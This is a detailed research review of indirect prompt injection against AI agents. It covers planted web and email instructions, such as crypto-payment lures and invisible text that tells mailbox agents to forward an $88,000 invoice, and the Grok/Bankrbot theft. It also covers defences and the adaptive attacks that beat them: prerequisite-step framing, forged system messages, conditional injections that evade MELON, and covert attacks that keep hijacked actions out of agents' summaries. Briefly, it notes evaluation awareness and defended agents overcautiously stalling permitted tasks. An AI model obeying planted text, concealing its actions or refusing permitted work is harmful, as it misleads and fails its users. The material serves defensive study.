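### What have criminals and pranksters planted?

There is plenty of evidence of planted text on the open web, and most of that text is harmless. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Google searched for familiar phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, then used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match and had people review the results. Many of the matches were articles about prompt injection.

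Most of the real prompt injections Google found were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, requests to add context to a summary, or efforts to keep AI programs away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. A small number were meant to steal data, and some contained commands to delete the files on the user's machine. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work and saw little sign that attackers had adopted the more advanced methods from published research.

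The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, which Google took as a sign of growing interest. Google does not give the number of cases, so if the category started small, the increase could be very few new pages.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, give the counts that Google left out. They searched about half of one month's Common Crawl, or about 1.2 billion web addresses, for nearly 4,000 known phrases and checked the matches by hand. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Results from two services that scan internet-connected machines brought the total to about 15,300.

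Site operators wrote about 80% of the instructions in Common Crawl, and visitors leaving comments wrote less than 2%. Across the whole collection, about 4,000 instructions were meant to protect a site's content from AI use, 3,000 to expose automated visitors and 1,500 to manipulate someone's reputation. The most common wording was an instruction to return random numbers.

The team then tested whether the planted text worked by having 13 models summarize the pages in 5,200 trials. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of trials when given the page as plain text. When the page kept its markup, which shows a model where text sits in the document, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates are for the crude instructions people have actually planted, most of which try to override the task directly. Both searches relied on known phrases, so they would mostly miss the plausible business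 language that OpenAI found most effective.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes a site that posed as documentation for Python software. The operator filled it with search terms so that a coding agent looking for help would find it. The operator also placed instructions outside the visible part of the page, telling the agent to resolve an error by buying a $3 licence by card or sending about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a given wallet. Human visitors saw a similar demand for payment. Zscaler traced ten code repositories to the same operator, each linked to a similar site.

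To see whether agents would pay, the company built one with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit. It ran the agent with 26 models in a sandbox, an isolated test environment with no real funds. Four models paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A Zscaler director told SC Media that the operator may have kept the sums small to stay within agents' usual spending limits and avoid fraud alerts (*Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*).

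Zscaler also found a fake site for DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text instructing models to treat it as the official site. No model accepted the fake site when given the genuine one for comparison. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

Criminals who use prompt injection in email have mostly targeted the AI filters that screen incoming messages, and the user's assistant may not be involved at all. Sublime Security, a firm that sells email protection, said in June 2026 that almost all the injections it saw in its own monitoring tried to persuade AI security tools that a malicious message was safe (Scholten and Filar, 2026, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*). A researcher named Wescott told IT Brew of a few dozen cases in one week in which phishers had added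 hidden, innocent-looking text to get past AI filters, but Wescott had not seen the trick work.

Hidden characters alone do not prove an injection either. Microsoft (2026) searched email for invisible characters, hoping to find instructions to AI systems. It first found the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After correcting for that, it mainly found a wave of finance-themed phishing whose senders used the characters to evade ordinary filters.

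By October 2026, some phishing emails included instructions for the user's AI assistant. The security firm Barracuda analysed one that seemed to come from the recipient's own mailbox. It had a password-protected attachment for the recipient and hidden instructions that could lead the assistant to present the message as genuine or urgent in its summary. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, notes that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

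A campaign that Sublime saw on 22 October 2026 comes closest to the invoice task. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the emails carried invoices for about $88,000, supposedly from a North American cybersecurity company. The senders posed as a founder or chief executive of the target organization and usually wrote to its financial controller. They invented an earlier exchange of messages and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. They also added an instruction, in invisible characters, for any agent reading the mailbox to forward the email and its PDF, unchanged, to what looked like the organization's own accounts-payable address.

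The instruction is probably more dangerous because it is modest. The agent does not have to pay anyone or send data outside the company, so a filter that looks for leaks would have little to flag. But an invoice forwarded from the financial controller's mailbox appears to have the controller's approval, which an email from the attacker would lack. When Sublime tried the email on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some repeated it in their summaries, and some recognized the injection and advised reporting it. Trent does not report that any agent forwarded the invoice or that any company paid it.

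### Has anyone lost money or data?

The clearest theft involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and Bankrbot, a bot with direct access to a cryptocurrency wallet. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), the attacker first sent Grok's wallet a digital membership token that gave Grok wider permissions, then asked Grok to decode a message in Morse code. The message was an order to transfer funds. Grok passed the order to Bankrbot, which sent the attacker three billion tokens worth about $150,000.

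Grok performed an ordinary decoding task for a member of the public. Bankrbot was the deputy that misused its authority, because it accepted an order from Grok regardless of who had written it. The attacker also needed the wider permissions, which he supplied himself.

The same paper describes a larger loss without an evident attack. A stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320 in cryptocurrency, and it sent its entire holding of another token, which its operator valued at about $450,000. Reports treated the transfer as an error. The stranger's message prompted it, but nothing in the account suggests that he tried to get more than he asked for.

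There is little evidence that the payment pages Zscaler reported caused any losses. The wallet named on the site had received money, but only in larger sums than the site requested, and Zscaler suspects these came from earlier frauds. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public database of incidents, nevertheless attributes financial losses to the campaigns. Zscaler's findings don't support that claim, but they don't fully rule it out, because card payments would not appear in the wallet.

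In May 2026 the security firm Darktrace wrote in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) that prompt injection had only a handful of documented victims. This carries some weight because Darktrace sells protection against such attacks and has no obvious reason to play them down. Sublime's admission that most injections it saw were aimed at filters carries some weight for the same reason.

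Most of the other reports also come from firms with something to sell, and some overstate their results. Zscaler claims "measurable real-world impact" based on tests in a sandbox with no spending limit. The firms' samples of planted text are still useful evidence that criminals are attempting these attacks, but their forecasts deserve more caution. This concern applies less to Khodayari and colleagues and to the Cornell Tech and Yale team, although that team also proposes its own system as the remedy.

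The small number of known losses is probably an undercount, though it is hard to say by how much. A hijacked agent acts through the user's account, so a bank or mail server records an ordinary payment or message. The text that caused it may be invisible to an investigator. If an agent had forwarded one of the $88,000 invoices and the accounts department had paid it, the company might well have recorded the loss as ordinary invoice fraud.

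## Can training, prompting or filtering stop prompt injection?

Developers have tried four main ways to make a model resist planted instructions. They mark off the untrusted text in the prompt, train the model to ignore instructions in that text, screen the text with a separate detector, or run a hidden test to see whether the text has changed the model's behaviour. All four stop many attacks their designers knew about, but none reliably stops an attacker who keeps revising an attack until it works. Some training methods from 2026 do make that much harder.

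### Marking and repeating text

The simplest defences change only the prompt. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) proposes ways to show a model which part of its context is data. With delimiting, the harness puts special symbols before and after the untrusted text, and the system prompt explains what they mean. With datamarking, the harness replaces every space in the text with a special symbol, and the system prompt tells the model to take no new instructions from marked text. If the symbol were a caret, the fourth email in the invoice task would reach the model as "please^forward^the^other^three".

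In sandwiching, the harness repeats the user's request after the tool's output, so the last thing the model reads before its next call is "pay the invoices in my inbox" rather than the attacker's email.

Google tried a version of spotlighting on Gemini that inserted a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack. Less of the protection therefore came from the model recognizing where the data began.

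### Training a model to rank its sources

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Operating systems solved that problem by giving some programs fewer privileges than others. The paper proposes training models to treat instructions similarly and follow the more privileged one when two conflict.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a training dataset from OpenAI, write the rule as a formula. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Go down the ranking from system to developer, user and tool, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i. Then

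Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if none is.

The model therefore obeys a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with everything above it. Suppose the user says to pay only known suppliers and an email demands payment to a new one. The model can't do both, so it ignores the email's demand. But an email that asks the agent to forward three messages doesn't contradict "pay the invoices in my inbox", so the rule, taken literally, lets the agent do both. OpenAI's Model Spec avoids this problem in its written rules by giving tool output no authority unless a higher-ranked party delegates it. The problem still matters in practice because many successful attacks add a step to the user's task and leave the rest alone.

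StruQ, a method that Sizhe Chen and others published in 2024, puts untrusted data in its own message type and trains the model on simulated injections to follow only the trusted prompt. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes a later method of the same kind. The developer takes an ordinary training example, such as a request to summarize an article together with the article, and inserts an instruction from a second example into the article. The model's own answer to the original request, generated without the inserted instruction, becomes the preferred response, and its answer to the inserted instruction becomes the rejected one. Training then makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Since the model wrote both answers, training should change little about it except which instruction it follows.

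### Detectors, secrets and second runs

A detector is a separate program that reads the tool output and labels it safe or unsafe. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Google sells a similar service, Model Armor, whose design is not public. Detectors are popular because a developer can add one without changing the main model.

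Data Sentinel uses a separate model to check suspect text. It tells that model to repeat a secret key once and ignore the suspect text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has evidently distracted it, and the system rejects the text. The designers trained this model to be especially easy to distract.

MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarize the tool outputs from the first run. In the invoice task, an agent that is only summarizing emails has no reason to pay a supplier, so the payment should appear only in the first run. If the agent forwards emails to a stranger in both runs, the instruction to forward them probably came from the emails, and MELON flags it.

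### *The Attacker Moves Second*

Most designers of these defences tested them against fixed attacks, which are lists of injections written before the defence existed. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and revises the attack against it. In spring 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break all eight defences they tried, with success rates consistently above 50% (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*). They reported that these attacks succeeded more often against defended agents than the original attacks had against undefended ones.

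In October, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger test, with attacks on 12 defences. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks, and they included every named method described so far except the instruction hierarchy. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, and they published the study in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading security conference.

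All their attacks used the same loop: propose some text, score the defended model's response, then keep and revise the best attempts. They ran this loop in four ways.

- **Gradients.** The attacker uses the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes of wording would help. The team considers this method unreliable and used it only on one jailbreak defence.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking model gets five tries per session, sees the result of each, and has its weights updated according to how well it did.
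- **Search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites promising earlier attempts, eight at a time, while another model scores each one from 1 to 10. The search stops after 800 attempts.
- **People.** More than 500 contestants competed for $20,000 in prizes. They watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls live and revised their text accordingly.

The search attack used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public test set of simulated office tasks with planted instructions. The table gives some of the results. The search counts as successful on a scenario if any of its attempts worked.

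| Defence | Fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search on GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
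| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The study's main result for spotlighting and sandwiching is that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while a search for successful attacks worked in over 95% of scenarios. The 1% figure comes from spotlighting on a model already trained with Meta SecAlign. On Gemini, spotlighting barely reduced the success rate of even the fixed attacks.

Meta SecAlign's designers reported a 2% success rate for fixed attacks on AgentDojo, but the search raised it to 96%. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in every case, though it only had to make the model print a set phrase. PIGuard was the most resistant detector, with an attack success rate of 71%, but Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard as without it. Some of PIGuard's resistance may therefore come from blocking a lot of legitimate text.

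The results for GPT-5 Mini are more encouraging. The fixed attack never worked on it, and spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger budget would raise these figures too, which is plausible but untested. A gap of 28 points over 80 scenarios is large, even though the search's results vary considerably from run to run. Spotlighting may well add some protection to a model that already resists most attacks.

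The contestants beat every defence they faced. In 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the contestants, as a group, in 100%. This comparison favours the contestants, because a scenario counted as a success for the group if any one of them succeeded, while the search had a single run. Of the three contestants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

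### Why the defences failed

The injections that beat sandwiching often presented the attacker's action as something the agent had to do first, such as a one-time check before it could use a chat channel. Repeating the user's request doesn't stop these injections, because the action appears to serve that request. Spotlighting has much the same weakness. A model can correctly identify which text is data and still treat it as useful information about how to finish the job.

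StruQ failed mostly because the attacker's text imitated a system message. This fits experiments by Ye and colleagues, in which models relied more on how a passage sounded than on the role markers around it. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that role training can also make a successful forgery more powerful, because the model has learned to give privileged text more influence.

Detectors failed because the injections looked harmless. One was a note that company policy required deleting a tracking file after every calendar change. A detector without access to the company's policies can't easily distinguish such a note from a genuine one, and blocking all such notes would block many genuine ones.

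The attack on Data Sentinel avoided the test by redefining the task. The system was supposed to judge the sentiment of a text, but the attacker wanted it to detect spam. The injected text described the task as spam detection, with sentiment as one of the clues. The model detected spam with over 80% accuracy, and Data Sentinel caught none of the attacks.

MELON works only if the injection has the same effect in both runs. An attacker who knows this can add a condition telling the model to ignore the injected instructions if it has been asked for a summary, which makes the second run look clean. On Llama 3.3 70B, this raised the search's success rate to 95%. When the attacker knew nothing about MELON, the rate was still 76%, because the search found by chance wording that worked only in the real run.

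Later studies also find that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, but they differ on how much more often. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small Qwen model and found that the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time on average, against 21.7% for the strongest fixed one. It attributes this to defences that judge a piece of tool output in isolation, without checking whether the agent's next action serves the user's task, and to training examples that cover too few attack strategies.

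How well a defence performs depends a lot on how good the attacker is. The automated attack in *Learning to Inject* (2026) succeeded only 21.88% of the time against Meta SecAlign, while the search by Nasr and colleagues beat the same defence in 96% of scenarios. Testing with only the weaker attack could have made the defence look fairly sound. Designing a strong attacker is hard partly because a good defence blocks nearly every early attempt, leaving an attacking model almost no successes to learn from. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) changed the training to get more out of those rare successes, and found leading defences vulnerable across 13 benchmarks.

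*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary code checked the model's answers before the user saw them, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. However, the test was about keeping secrets, and code can easily search an answer for a known secret. It has no similarly simple way to check whether the user wanted a payment.

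### How realistic were the attackers?

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers advantages that most criminals lack. The search could make 800 attempts, and its feedback included what the agent did each time and, against detectors, the detector's confidence score. A criminal who emails a stranger's assistant may never learn what the assistant did.

But most successful attacks didn't need such a large budget. Against Gemini, they took a median of 13 to 46 attempts, depending on the defence. An attacker can also practise in private on a copy of the same product. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that attacked an AI-run vending machine in the company's office. It refined its attacks on a simulation, then used them on the real machine, where it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order. The simulation closely matched the real system, and an outsider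 might not have one that good.

The study also tested most defences one at a time, whereas a careful company would combine several. The results for the few combinations it tested are not very encouraging. The search got past PIGuard in 61% of scenarios on an ordinary Llama model and in 64% on the version with Meta SecAlign's training, though the median number of attempts needed rose from 45 to 93. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack was bound to fail against these in most of the chosen scenarios.

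They also accept that detectors are useful against unskilled attackers. Detectors may therefore help against most of the planted text now on the web, which Khodayari and colleagues found to be largely crude. But detectors also raise false alarms. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentSentry* that one common type interfered with 61–65% of harmless tasks, which is too many for most users to put up with.

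### Cleaning the text before the agent acts on it

Two defences from 2026 try to remove the attacker's instructions and let the agent carry on. Yu and colleagues have the model state, before each tool call, what data it expects, in what format, and within what limits. Another call to the model then extracts only that data from the result. For example, an agent that needs an email address receives only the address, not the comments field beside it. For tasks that need a long text, such as summaries, the system first shows the text to a model, checks whether it triggers a tool call, and removes the words responsible if it does.

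With both steps in place, the strongest of three fixed attacks succeeded at most about 0.5% of the time on three models, compared with 22–30% without a defence. Yu and colleagues tested no adaptive attacks. The defence also made the agents much less useful. When there was no attack, Qwen3-32B completed 84% of its tasks without a defence and 45% or less with both steps.

AgentSentry, a system proposed by Zhang and colleagues, checks whether each action comes from the user's request or from text in a tool result. When the agent has read a tool result and proposes its next step, AgentSentry re-runs that step several times without executing any actions. In one re-run, it replaces the user's request with a question asking which exact passages in the tool result, if any, are meant to direct the agent. It then removes those passages and re-runs the step with the user's original request. If the user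 asked for a payment to a known supplier, the agent should still propose it. If the agent had proposed forwarding emails and no longer does, that action depended on the removed text, and the agent continues from the cleaned version.

None of the 949 fixed attacks succeeded against AgentSentry on any of the three models tested. Zhang and colleagues also wrote 36 attacks aimed at how AgentSentry itself works. Of these, 19 worked on an undefended agent, and AgentSentry stopped 17 of them. These 36 attacks are a much weaker test than an automated search with hundreds of attempts. In longer tasks, where the injection might act many steps after the agent read it, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. AgentSentry also roughly doubled the time each task took.

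The two attacks that got past AgentSentry presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. Yu and colleagues describe the same gap in their own method. In their example, a contact entry lists the attacker's address as a doctor's. The address has the right format and contains no instruction, so there is nothing to remove, and neither method would stop a forged invoice for the same reason.

### Training against stronger attacks

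Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from earlier research on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks failed, but generating new attacks during training gave real but limited robustness. Several teams have since tried the second method on language models.

OpenAI's IH-Challenge trains a model on attacks written by a second model, which tests each attack on the first and revises it within a fixed budget. The model in training learns from the final version. A short program grades every answer, so the model can't get a good score by persuading a lenient judge. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini this way and had people attack it adaptively. It followed the higher-ranked instruction in 88.2% of cases, up from 63.8% before training. Users' preference scores for its ordinary answers fell slightly.

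OpenAI goes further by also training the attacker, GPT-Red. It rewards GPT-Red for causing failures, and rewards a group of defending models for resisting the attacks while still completing their tasks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of one large category of GPT-Red's attacks. But GPT-5.6 had trained against this attacker, and a different one might find other weaknesses. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used teams of cooperating AI agents to attack Gemini and open-weight models. It found that some injections succeeded against even the most robust model, and that more capable attackers succeeded more often.

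The most informative public test comes from Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*. The team includes designers of StruQ and Meta SecAlign, as well as Chawin Sitawarin, who built the search attack for *The Attacker Moves Second*. They trace Meta SecAlign's failure partly to its weak training attacks and partly to the quantity that the training minimizes:

−log σ( β [ log P(g|x′)/P₀(g|x′) − log P(b|x′)/P₀(b|x′) ] )

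Here x′ is a text containing an injection, g is the response that obeys the user, and b is the response that obeys the attacker. P is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a response, and P₀ is the probability that the original, undefended model assigned to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant.

The formula rewards the new model for preferring g more strongly than the original model did. But x′ often led the original model to prefer b, so even a modest improvement makes the quantity small, and training then does little to strengthen the preference further. Chen and colleagues change only the two P₀ terms, replacing x′ with x, the same text without the injection. The original model strongly prefers g without an attack, so the new model now has to prefer g at least as strongly under attack.

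They combined this change with stronger training attacks. Each was the best of 240 attempts against a small Llama model, and they reused the saved attacks to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B. They then rebuilt the search attack of Nasr and colleagues and gave it 800 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The attack succeeded in 81.3% of scenarios against the undefended Qwen model, 78.8% with Meta SecAlign's training and 8.8% (seven scenarios) with SecPO. The model completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

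Both changes made the model harder to attack. In a simpler test without tools, a similar search succeeded against Meta SecAlign's version of the Qwen model in 93.7% of cases. Training on stronger attacks alone reduced this to 60.9%, and the new formula brought it down to 13.3%.

This is good evidence that training can do far more than the results of 2025 suggested, but training is not enough to rely on alone. A successful attack on the SecPO model cost about $35 on average, up from $6, which is still very little compared with an $88,000 invoice. Chen and colleagues don't consider the problem solved and expect that stronger attacks may defeat their model.

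Training of this kind can also make an agent too cautious. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) asked models to change a password. The undefended model found the verification code with its tools and changed the password, while a defended one stopped to ask the user for the code, although the user had told it to complete the task without help. Dhouib and colleagues count this as a failure, and it was one for that user. But in the tests on Circle's wallets, the same reluctance would have kept agents from reading a passcode and lifting their own spending cap.

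RAISED includes many training tasks in which the agent must act on legitimate guidance from a tool, and it trains the model to respond to a text containing an injection just as the original model responds to the same text without the injection. On one Gemma model, it reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 39.5% to 1.0%, with almost no loss of usefulness. Dhouib and colleagues designed it for fixed attacks, so its resistance to adaptive ones is unknown.

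The attacks that still succeed against SecPO mostly resemble social engineering. In one, from a benchmark of fixed attacks, a project's README contained a claim that the code would pass its tests only if the agent also wrote and ran an extra program using MD5, a weak method of fingerprinting data. The agent did so and also made the repair the user had asked for. Across that benchmark, the agent completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 cases where the attack succeeded, so a user who checked only the result might not have noticed the attack.

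SecPO relies on someone telling the model which text to trust, and trains it to disregard instructions in the rest. Chen and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to train a model to reliably follow an instruction in untrusted text only when the user's request authorizes it. The invoice agent needs this ability because it has to act on a stranger's request for payment.

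## How resistant are today's models, and how is that measured?

Some commercial models now resist nearly every planted instruction in published tests, but results vary widely with test conditions. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, no attack worked in one coding environment, but most eventually worked when the model operated a computer through the screen. A success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what the agent was doing, who attacked it, how many attempts they had and whether the developer's other safeguards were on.

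### How AgentDojo scores an agent

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo in 2024, and researchers still use it widely to compare attacks and defences. It simulates a bank, an office with email and a calendar, a messaging service and a travel agency. These four environments contain 97 ordinary user tasks in total, such as paying a bill. Each environment also has attacker tasks, such as sending money to the attacker's account.

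The test pairs user tasks with attacker tasks from the same environment. The version in *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) has 949 pairs, including 560 in the office environment and 144 in the bank environment. For each pair, the agent works on the user's task, and the attacker's instruction is somewhere in the material the agent will read.

Afterwards, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts and scores usefulness and security separately. For the invoice task, the usefulness check would look for a correct payment to each supplier, and the security check would look for a copy of the emails at the attacker's address. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent carried out the attacker's task. Researchers also run the user tasks without any attack to measure how much a defence interferes with normal work.

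Both the usefulness and security scores are needed because an agent that refuses every task is perfectly secure but useless. A hijacked agent can also pass on usefulness while failing on security, for example by forwarding the emails and then paying every invoice correctly.

AgentDojo's main weakness as a measure of today's models is that it relies on a set of ready-made attacks. These are public, so developers can train against them. Most published defences that stopped such attacks failed once researchers revised the attacks. A fixed set is still useful for comparing two versions of the same agent with little effort.

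### Would the user notice?

AgentDojo's security score is the same whether the agent tells the user what it did or keeps quiet about it. Lee and colleagues therefore divide successful attacks into overt ones, where the agent's final answer reveals the attacker's action, and covert ones, where it doesn't. The two rates add up to the usual one:

attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate

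Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful attacks to see why some were overt and others covert. In 71% of the overt cases, the agent finished the attacker's task and went straight to its final answer. In 68% of the covert cases, it first went back to the user's task. Their explanation is that such agents' final answers mostly describe whatever they did last. An agent that forwards the emails and then pays the invoices will tend to report only the payments.

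The researchers then designed an attack that steers the agent back to the user's task. On four models, its covert success rate was 3.8 to 12.0 percentage points higher than that of the strongest existing attack, and it remained higher under all five defences they tested. The models included Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind current models, so the rates may be out of date. The mechanism should still matter for newer agents that summarize their own work in the same way.

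In the study, GPT-4o judged whether each answer mentioned the attacker's action, and the researchers compared its judgements with those of another model and of people. They did not test whether real users notice the action. If an answer lists five payments, including one to a stranger, the attack counts as overt, though a busy user could easily miss that payment. Even a user who notices learns of the payment only after the agent has made it. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on an agent's summary as a security check. A log of tool calls kept by the harness would include the forwarded emails even if the agent's answer left them out.

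### What developers report about their own models

Developers usually publish safety results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic gives the most detail on prompt injection. The table combines figures from Anthropic's account of its browser defences, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a report by the news site VentureBeat on Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol comes from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

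| Model | Setting | Attacker, attempts and safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser | Anthropic's adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per scenario | 8.0% of attempts on the model alone; 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Test by the security firm Gray Swan | Strong attacks; 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, in a constrained environment | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
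| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through the screen | 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through the screen | 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards; 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios, in Anthropic's own software | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect prompt injection | One overall score | 2.87% |

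It isn't clear whether product safeguards, which can make a large difference, were on in the Gray Swan tests or the GPT-6 Sol test. In Anthropic's browser test, the improved safeguards lowered four models' attack success rates from 8.0–13.8% without safeguards to 1.4–2.4%. Adding these safeguards helped more than switching from the weakest of the four models to the strongest. The older safeguards lowered Opus 4.5's rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%.

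These browser rates are the share of attack attempts that succeeded. An attacker who gets 100 attempts at a scenario needs only one to work, so the share of scenarios with at least one successful attack could be well above 1.4%.

Anthropic found that the largest gains in agent safety from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, released in July 2026, were in resistance to prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browsing. On Gray Swan's test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. In the browser test, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, which is impressive, particularly if the attacker still had 100 attempts per scenario, as in the 2025 version. But 129 scenarios are not many. If they were a random sample of what an agent meets, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty.

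Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), makes a slightly stronger claim, calling the model "more resistant".

However, the card reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Since the model did well on the reported injection tests, the weakness presumably lies in something those tests don't capture well. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for developers, lists pasted text in user messages among the areas where the model behaves differently from Opus 5. This difference may be connected to the weakness, though that is a guess. When a user pastes a stranger's email into a request, the stranger's words appear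 under the user's role marker, so the model loses one of its main clues about who wrote them.

Anthropic released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards are aimed at users who want help with something dangerous, so there is no particular reason to expect Fable to resist instructions planted in an email better than Mythos does. Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), notes that the system card has a section on prompt injection in agents.

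Test results for the newest models are also harder to interpret, because the models often recognize that they are being tested. In Anthropic's audits of general behaviour, 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored high on evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. A high score means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

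These findings come from other kinds of tests, but the concern also applies to injection tests. A model that recognizes that a mailbox is simulated may be more suspicious of a strange email there than it would be in a real one. The published attack success rates would then be too low.

For GPT-6 Sol, Cross reports 99.99% resistance to direct attacks on the instruction hierarchy and 97.13% resistance to indirect injection. The second figure, from OpenAI's results of 7 October, is the one that matters for an agent that reads other people's text. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November.

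### Many attempts, many agents

If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each injection attempt succeeds independently with probability p, reducing p from 1% to 0.1% lowers the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds from about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) to about 10%. But an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts is back at about 63%. A tenfold improvement in the model therefore means the attacker must send about ten times as many emails for the same chance of success, and sending emails costs almost nothing.

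An attacker can also send one message to many people. If a million agents read it and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying, the expected number of hijacked agents is 1,000, even though the developer could truthfully report 99.9% resistance.

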